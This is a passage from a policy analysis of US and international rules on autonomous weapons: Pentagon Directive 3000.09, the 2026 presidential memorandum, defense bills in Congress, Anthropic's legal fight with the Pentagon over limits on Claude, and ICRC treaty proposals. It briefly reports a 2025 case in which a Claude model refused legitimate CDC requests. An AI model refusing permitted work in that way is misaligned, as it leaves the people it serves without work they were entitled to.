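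If the operator of a small armed drone over a village points to one man on the screen, and the drone follows and attacks only him, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the drone instead searches the village for anyone who appears to be carrying a rifle, it is selecting its own targets, because "armed men" is a general class, not a specific group. This is true even if an operator watches and can intervene. No exemption covers weapons that target people, so the drone would need both senior reviews even if it used only non-lethal force.

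The officials would then ask the drone's designers how it distinguishes a fighter from a farmer with a hunting rifle, and what it does when a man drops his weapon and raises his hands. An unsatisfactory answer should be enough to stop the program. But if the tests and the lawyers satisfied them, the officials could approve a drone that kills people without anyone looking at them first.

| | Ship's missile defense in automatic mode | Drone whose operator chooses each person | Drone that picks out people itself |
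|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the targets | Software | The operator | Software |
| Category | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, even if an operator supervises it |
| Senior approval | Exempt | Exempt | Needed before development and before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives it |
| Testing, training and legal review | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Does a person have to choose each target? | No | Yes, or the drone moves to another category | No |

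### The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026

Presidents have set broader rules for AI in national security. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, encouraged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI, but with restrictions. A companion framework prohibited some uses, including removing people from the process when a president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. For other uses with a high potential for harm, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and have trained people oversee it.

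President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The new memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced AI models widely available to their staff "without delay". It also prohibits using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It does not mention nuclear weapons, although it calls for a classified annex that may do so.

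The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, when it criticizes America's competitors for using AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The White House instead requires American AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system works and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed".

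This definition is more concrete than anything in the intelligence agencies' assessment, but it does not require a person to do the monitoring or the correction to come before the damage. If "system" means a single munition, the one in the valley that has lost contact with its operator is not controllable. If it means all munitions of that type, engineers could satisfy the definition by fixing the software after the first one had hit the airport.

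The memorandum also addresses the government's control over the AI systems its forces use. After the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable or change an AI system on which American forces depend. The White House also wants the new version of Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An autonomous drone on a mission that a commander had lawfully ordered would seem to meet that test, whether or not a person approved each attack.

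The White House gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive. The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, so the updated rules for autonomous weapons were due a month before the testing methods.

Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, was worried about the speed and warned in a letter of 12 June that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary would then have a reason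 to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the drone effort, had anyone assigned to reducing civilian harm. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys and that his team had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. His trust has some basis, since commanders dislike weapons that might attack their own troops. But that incentive protects American soldiers better than foreign civilians, whose deaths are a less obvious sign that a weapon is unreliable.

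The White House also wants the department to review the directive every year, whereas the 2023 version could have stood for up to ten. That is probably an improvement, although each review is also a chance to loosen the rules. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

### The AI strategy and a command for autonomous warfare

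The department had started to move faster before the June memorandum. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, withdrew older restrictions on drones and allowed commanders to buy and test small ones themselves. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote in a memo described in Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. Letting units test their own drones can reveal problems that engineers would not think of, but the people who judge a drone's safety may then be the same people who urgently want to use it.

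The department's AI strategy followed in January 2026. In it, Hegseth set the goal of an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", NOTUS reports. He also ordered that companies selling AI models to the department accept "any lawful use" of them. According to Arms Control Today, the order implied that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints. The term "lawful" allows a wide range of uses, because if a company cannot add limits in its contract, the only remaining limits come from law and department policy, and Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any type of weapon.

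In July, Hegseth created a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Judging by the title, "direct reporting portfolio manager", this person mostly oversees programs and purchases. The manager could still affect human control by insisting on common controls and tests for many drones.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, on the same level as Central Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In a one-page memo of 30 November, the planning team, called Project Agincourt, said it intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command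 reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The team plans to consult Congress by the end of December. If no legislation follows, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo quoted in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command's mission in the memo is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment.

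The directive would bind the new command like any other, whether or not its mission statement repeats the rules. The armed services develop and test weapons and certify their operators, while combatant commanders use the weapons as approved. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it might take on both roles. US Special Operations Command already does, and the directive gives it the duties of both a service and a combatant command. Combining these roles in the new command would make the outside officials in the senior review more important.

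### The department's case for moving faster

The best argument for the department's approach is that the last seconds before an attack are often a bad time to exercise judgment. A commander planning the day before can study maps, consult a lawyer and choose another weapon, while an operator with a blurred image and ten seconds to decide cannot. Requiring that operator's approval would not necessarily add much thought to the decision. Such a rule would also forbid the automatic mode of ship defenses that the US Navy has relied on for decades, unless it had exceptions, in which case officials would again have to decide which level of control is appropriate for each weapon.

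The department also says that people remain responsible when they use autonomous systems. Its official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. A commander who sends an untested drone into a crowded town is therefore responsible for that decision. The department thus treats human control as the work of the whole institution, including those who test weapons and those who prosecute their misuse.

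Delays in adopting military AI can also kill people. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes the rescue of two crew members after the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026. The rescue involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, all of whom would have been safer if the jet's mission had needed no crew. The paper also notes that a single small attack drone in Ukraine typically requires three to six people. An army that cannot reduce that number will have fewer drones in the air or more soldiers near the front. The White House also says AI can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, delaying it with unnecessary paperwork puts civilians at risk, and no investigation will record that harm.

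This is a strong case for uncrewed aircraft but a weaker one for autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, and a person can still choose its targets. The case for removing that person depends on jamming, operator shortages and the speed of attacks, and the argument about speed needs separate evidence.

The directive also probably causes little of the delay. Bondar and Mande want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises. The senior review would not prevent this, because it begins only with formal development, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Directive 3000.09 has never required the "indefinite caution" that they reasonably warn "is not a neutral posture." It is also unclear how far ahead Russia is. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded a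 drone with full autonomy from start to finish, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The department's argument is weakest where it relies on the department's own diligence. If testing and command responsibility replace a person who approves each attack, they have to be very good. Yet the department keeps its reviews secret, and its leaders treat delay as the main danger. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the White House of paying "lip service" to legal protections. That is too harsh a description of the testing requirements, which are specific and have deadlines, but outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the military is meeting them.

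### The dispute over definitions

Almost everything in the directive depends on which category a weapon belongs to, so critics have looked for cases in which the categories fail.

In Tan's best example, reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later an officer sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. The drones are semi-autonomous because the officer selected a specific group of targets. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the officer selected or have begun to select targets themselves. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify this, and it should, since an officer or a drone could easily lose track of which tanks belonged to the original formation.

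He is less convincing when he leaves open whether a broad description such as "any armored vehicle" could count as a specific group. Under the glossary, even a particular model of tank is too general to qualify.

A single weapon can also fit both the autonomous and semi-autonomous categories. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Tan concludes that such a drone is semi-autonomous only because of how people choose to use it. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring senior review of any weapon that has both modes, even if its crews plan to use only the semi-autonomous one. However, the test is whether anyone *intends* a mode to be autonomous. A drone might have all the software needed for autonomous operation but no official autonomous mode, and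 a later update could add one. Commanders need approval to make such a change, but the rule works only if they know what the update does.

Bondar and Mande's more basic objection is that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a device that flies and explodes, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would extend the definition to any agent, including a program, that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Otherwise, the department could review each drone without ever reviewing the program that commands them.

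The proposal makes sense for software that gives the order to attack, but its effect on decision-support systems is less clear. If an officer must approve each target on a list, the software doesn't engage targets by itself, so the new definition wouldn't cover it either, however much it shaped the officer's choice. Bondar and Mande also suggest covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This far broader wording could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and three of the Pentagon's busiest officials can't review every update to every such program.

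Tan prefers to keep the existing definitions and add to them. He wants the department to explain how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, since it is not obvious whether such an agent is a weapon, a decision-support system or a member of the staff. Horowitz thinks the current text can already adapt, and he would rather Congress write the central role of human decisions into law. The two positions are compatible, because better definitions would clarify which weapons officers should send for review but not how much human judgment reviewers should require.

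## The view that law and contracts should limit military AI

The Pentagon can change its own definitions of autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and President Trump ordered a new version of the whole directive with only a memorandum. Members of Congress have therefore tried to put limits on military AI into law. The AI company Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its contracts, which led to a dispute that is still in the courts.

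The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued for a law in a June letter to the House and Senate armed services committees. It objected that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the department can rewrite the policy at any time without a vote in Congress.

Officers have to follow the directive while it is in force, but the officials who can relax it are also under pressure to field weapons. That pressure is greatest in a war, when a drone is nearly ready and the testers want three more months. Even a law that copied the directive word for word would help, because the department could not drop a requirement without a public vote in Congress.

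Limits written into law are hard to change. Rounds warned that such policies quickly go out of date, which is a reason not to fix too much detail in statute. Congress could legislate only the rules that should outlast any particular technology, such as requiring a way to stop a weapon, and leave the test methods to the department.

### The limits that Congress has enacted

In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One such safeguard is the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision states a policy but sets no penalty or test. The principle also covers only how the decision is carried out, so people could satisfy it even if the president ordered a response because warning software had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

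Even so, the statement has outlasted the nuclear rule in President Biden's framework. President Trump could rescind the framework by himself, but he could not repeal an act of Congress.

Most of the other enacted provisions require the department to report and do not limit what it can build. It must tell the defense committees when it changes Directive 3000.09 and report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The fiscal year 2026 act also requires it to notify Congress of waivers. The Institute for Law & AI counts this requirement among the act's notable provisions, along with a new steering committee to prepare the department for advanced AI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs will lead that committee. They also grant waivers and take part in both senior reviews, so Congress has not added an outside check.

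The heads of intelligence agencies have a similar duty to track how well their AI performs, including whether it is lawful and trustworthy, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

Reports give Congress some power, because a committee that learns of a waiver can hold a hearing or cut a program's funding. But the committee may learn of the waiver only after the department has granted it.

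### Proposals for the fiscal year 2027 act

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June 2026 draft of the next defense act. Most of the draft's language on AI comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to Arms Control Today. Substantial parts come from another bill, by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

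The table applies the committee's main clauses to the loitering munition that might mistake an airport's radar for a military one.

| Clause | What it would require | Effect on the munition in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and responsibility | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | Little change, since the commander who launches it is already accountable |
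| Supervision | Operators can supervise the weapon, intervene or end the attack, and take manual control as a fail-safe | A version that nobody can call back would probably fail |
| Records | The weapon keeps its target selection data and logic | Investigators could learn why it chose the airport |
| Review and testing | The senior review becomes law, with set criteria for tests in realistic conditions | A secretary could not abolish the review alone |
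| Incident repository | The department records failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Engineers could find out about a near miss in another unit |
| Nuclear weapons | No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation | None |

The supervision clause would make the biggest change, because the directive leaves supervision optional, but the clause would not require a person to approve each attack. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing clause depends on an office whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

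Jamming is a harder case because a munition with a working abort command at launch could be out of radio contact ten minutes later, leaving its operator unable to intervene. Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would allow an uncrewed weapon that loses contact to attack only targets that an operator had already selected. A munition that found a radar after losing contact could not attack it unless an operator had selected that particular radar beforehand.

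Schiff's bill would also require weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the department could not weaken the requirement by revising the principles.

Other parts of the bill are less practical. Each attack, or class of attacks, would need a designated commander with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who could be a general on another continent. The bill also counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Because of the "or", even a homing missile aimed at a chosen ship would seem to be both autonomous and semi-autonomous.

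A House subcommittee proposed updating the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems (section 1513 in a House Armed Services Committee document). The proposal would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including developing targets and choosing weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The guidelines would cover decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. But the department would write them itself, so the proposal only partly answers the complaint that the department sets its own rules.

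The Senate committee left out some stricter proposals, including Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Under the committee's text, software could still recommend targets for a nuclear missile, provided that it did not decide whether to launch. The committee was also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators had been. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

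None of these clauses was law in early December 2026. On 8 December the House had the text of a negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but both chambers still had to vote on it. In *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, Carter (2026) reported that the bill meets the president's request for defense spending except for an extra $350 billion. The clauses above are the committees' and senators' versions, and negotiators may have changed or dropped any of them.

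### The September survey of officials

Some current and former officials share the worry behind these bills. In a survey released on 2 September 2026, dozens of them put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 percent or more. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

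The survey shows that some people who have worked inside the government share the concern, but the headline figure does not show how common it is. "Dozens" could be a large share of sixty respondents or a small share of six hundred. Officials who already worry about AI are also more likely to answer questions about losing control of it, which could inflate the figure.

The 10 percent figure reflects what people believe about an event with no track record, and is not a measurement. On the intelligence agencies' scale, a 10 percent chance is "very unlikely", but it can still matter if the outcome is bad enough. Losing control of AI also covers far more than a munition hitting the wrong radar, so the answers are little help in choosing between the Senate's clauses.

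### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's terms limited how the department could use Claude models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had a special version, Claude Gov. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". This account draws on the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

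The two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The department did not at first treat the restrictions as a danger. It granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall, during talks about a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From early December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He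 also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential to the country.

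Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access that the department wanted.

### The president's ban and the strikes on Iran

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The administration nevertheless allowed six months to phase it out. Trump accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights and of endangering troops. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

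The United States attacked Iran with Claude's help within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The command declined to comment on specific systems. The article does not link Claude to a particular strike. The reported uses were probably within Anthropic's terms, because they were decision support rather than autonomous warfare.

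The episode partly supports both sides. It is hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by Claude if commanders relied on it in a major attack the same day. But experts told the Journal that replacing Claude would take months, and a military that depends so heavily on one supplier has good reason to care about that supplier's terms.

Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

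### The court cases

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit), it challenged the designation made under a 2018 act on government supply chain security. In a federal district court in California, it challenged a designation made under a separate defense procurement law, together with the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott order.

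The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government first claimed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment, but the company has no such access, and the government backed away from that claim. It then argued that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that officials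 had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair process. She added that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its information systems was a national security risk, and that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

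The rulings conflict only in part. Lin set aside the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and the designation under the procurement law, while the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain under the 2018 act. They disagree on the Constitution, since Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit majority found no violation. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that request was still pending in November. The D.C. Circuit's September decision is therefore the latest ruling, and it lets the department keep Claude out of its supply chain.

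CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticized the court's decision for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The judges' concern about unpredictability also applies to other companies' models. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability is a reason to keep Claude out of the department's information systems, it is a stronger reason to keep any black-box model from choosing whom to kill. Amodei had argued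 something close to this in his emails.

### Whether companies should set limits

President Trump's main objection was that a private company should not decide how the armed forces fight. That decision belongs to the commander in chief, whom voters can remove, and the leaders he appoints. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a more measured version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier on which missions depend creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

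Government lawyers cited a 2025 case in which a Claude model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The case shows that software can refuse legitimate work. It does not show that Anthropic could have switched off Claude in the middle of an operation, because the monitoring in Claude Gov, the government version, could not block a request or change the model's behavior.

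The objection still has a lot of merit. Citizens did not elect Amodei and cannot vote him out if they dislike his limits. A different company might refuse to support a war that Congress had authorized, or tighten its terms to win a higher price. Even a company with good judgment today can get new owners or change its policies.

Anthropic replied that it did not want this power. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that announces in advance that it will not sell its product for two purposes does not set policy for a buyer who can go elsewhere. But this argument is weaker when there are only a few good suppliers and switching takes months.

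A supplier also knows things about its product that the buyer does not. A helicopter manufacturer that states a maximum load is not making military policy, and officers have good reason to heed the limit. Amodei's limit on autonomous warfare was mostly of this kind, because it was based on how Claude had behaved in training and tests, and better models could make it unnecessary. The limit on surveillance was also based partly on reliability, but it depended too on the view that existing law permits too much. That view is a political judgment, so the objection to unelected companies applies much more strongly to it.

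The objection to Anthropic's terms does not apply to limits set by Congress. If a statute prohibited certain uses, they would no longer be "lawful uses", and the ban would cover every supplier. The objection therefore also supports such legislation, which Congress has been slow to pass.

Contracts are a weak guarantee because one company's refusal restrains the military only until another company takes the work. As relations with Anthropic soured, the department reached deals to use models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in classified settings, the Journal reported. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause applies to every supplier. A company might win narrower promises alongside it, but the department can prefer a competitor that asks for none. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

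A statute would be harder to escape, but someone would have to enforce it. Few people could sue over a drone's software before it was used, and survivors of a mistaken strike abroad would struggle to bring a case in an American court. The D.C. Circuit's April order also suggests that judges will be reluctant to interfere during a war. Congress would have to do most of the enforcing, which it can do by refusing to fund munitions that nobody can call back.

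## Governments that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

An act of Congress can restrain only American forces, so even the strictest Senate clause would leave other countries free to build munitions that nobody can call back. A treaty could restrain any of them that joined it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that asked for one at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

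The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes the laws that protect them, has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021, but it does not want to ban all of them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal argument in detail.

### Judging an attack in advance

Under the law of war's rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". The law gives no formula for weighing the destruction of a radar against the deaths of a busload of civilians, so somebody has to make a judgment, and both the expected harm and the military advantage can change quickly.

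Suppose the commander in the valley launches the loitering munition at nine o'clock so that friendly aircraft can pass at ten. At half past nine the munition detects the enemy radar. By then headquarters has cancelled the flight, so destroying the radar would achieve much less. A bus of evacuees has also broken down beside the radar. A strike that was lawful at nine may now be unlawful, but the munition only compares signals with its library and cannot detect either change.

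Most of the ICRC's case depends on the fact that people who activate an autonomous weapon generally do not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC argues that, to obey the law, they must be sure in advance that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time while it is active. They can be sure of this only if the possibilities are few, so the ICRC wants limits on the weapon's targets, the area it searches and how long it is active.

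Software may get better at some of this. A munition with a data link could receive news of the cancelled flight, and a program might count the people on a road more accurately than a tired officer. The ICRC replies that the law assigns these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. This reply is stronger on who must make the judgment than on whether civilians would be safer. The argument is also much weaker on the open ocean, where little may change between launch and strike.

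The argument is strongest for weapons that target people. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A civilian stealing weapons from a base loses legal protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if the aim is to sell them. Human soldiers also get these cases wrong, but they can hold their fire and look again, and the law requires them to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. The ICRC adds that using a swarm of drones that could not recognize surrender or injury might amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which is itself a violation.

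### Responsibility and the spread of cheap weapons

Suppose the munition hits the airport's radar and kills two technicians. The commander followed the instructions for an approved weapon, the engineers had good test results, and nobody was watching when it struck. Investigators could probably establish all of this and still find nobody to convict, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness.

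Negotiators in Geneva have tried to address this in a draft that their chair revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that governments must ensure individual accountability. The principle is sound, but it doesn't supply the intent that a prosecutor would have to prove.

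The argument from responsibility is weaker than it seems. A pilot who bombs a hospital after an honest mistake may also escape punishment. Autonomy makes accountability harder mainly because there may be no pilot, and so no single decision for investigators to examine. A rule holding the commander responsible for every strike within the search area would fix part of this problem without a ban.

The third worry is that these weapons will spread. The ICRC predicts in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that armed groups and criminals will use them. The cost of the technology supports this prediction. The expensive part of an autonomous drone is the software, which costs almost nothing to copy once written. A gang with fifty drones and two trained pilots could then fly all fifty at once. The ICRC also worries about police use. Human rights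 law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a drone that attacks whoever matches a profile could hardly meet that standard.

A treaty could stop the governments that joined it from producing and exporting the worst weapons. This could also limit the supply to armed groups, which often buy or capture weapons that governments have made, though it would not stop a gang from writing its own software.

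The ICRC is less persuasive when it answers the claim that new weapons will be more precise. It points to the devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars, but ordinary bombs and shells did much of that damage, so the devastation is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

### The two-tier approach

The ICRC and many governments want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The first tier would contain two bans.

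One proposed ban covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The user would need to know what the sensors measure, what pattern triggers an attack and how the weapon is likely to go wrong. The other covers weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning any system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

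All other autonomous weapons would fall in the second tier, with limits on how armed forces use them. The most important concerns targets. The ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A hotel becomes a lawful target when troops are sleeping in it and stops being one after they leave. A tank's status is much more stable, so a commander can judge it in advance. The negotiators' December text was weaker than the ICRC's proposal on several points:

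| Subject | ICRC proposal | December 2025 rolling text |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | Ban on use where effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No specific ban |
| Targets | Only military objectives by nature | "Military objects" |
| Duration and area | Limits on both | Limits on both, with a defined perimeter |
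| Number of attacks | Limited | Limited |
| Civilians in the area | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Reduce the likelihood of harm |
| Supervision | A person can supervise, intervene and deactivate as far as feasible; otherwise the weapon must destroy or disable itself | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both |

The negotiators also worded most of the second tier as what governments "should" do. By July 2026 the draft also no longer included the limit on targets. The ICRC still thought the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, because it kept the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, the measures for human control and the requirements for realistic testing. But the ICRC warned that the missing provisions "significantly undermine" the draft.

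The scope of the first ban is unclear. In its legal paper, the ICRC worries most about weapons that keep learning after launch, because they may behave in ways nobody tested. But near the end of the paper, it also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. Most modern software for recognizing objects in images uses machine learning, even if it learns nothing new in the field. On that reading, the ban could cover a large share of the autonomous weapons now in development, including some that testers know well. The December text is clearer because it addresses only systems that could significantly change their own mission parameters without human involvement.

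The negotiators also had to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained the definition shortly before the group adopted its report. The definition covers any system that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator's intervention, whatever its designers intended. It would include a drone that has the necessary software but no official autonomous mode, which might escape the Pentagon's senior review. Like the Pentagon's directive, the Geneva definition also covers a weapon whose users specify only a class of targets, such as a type of radar.

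### What the rules would require of an anti-radar munition

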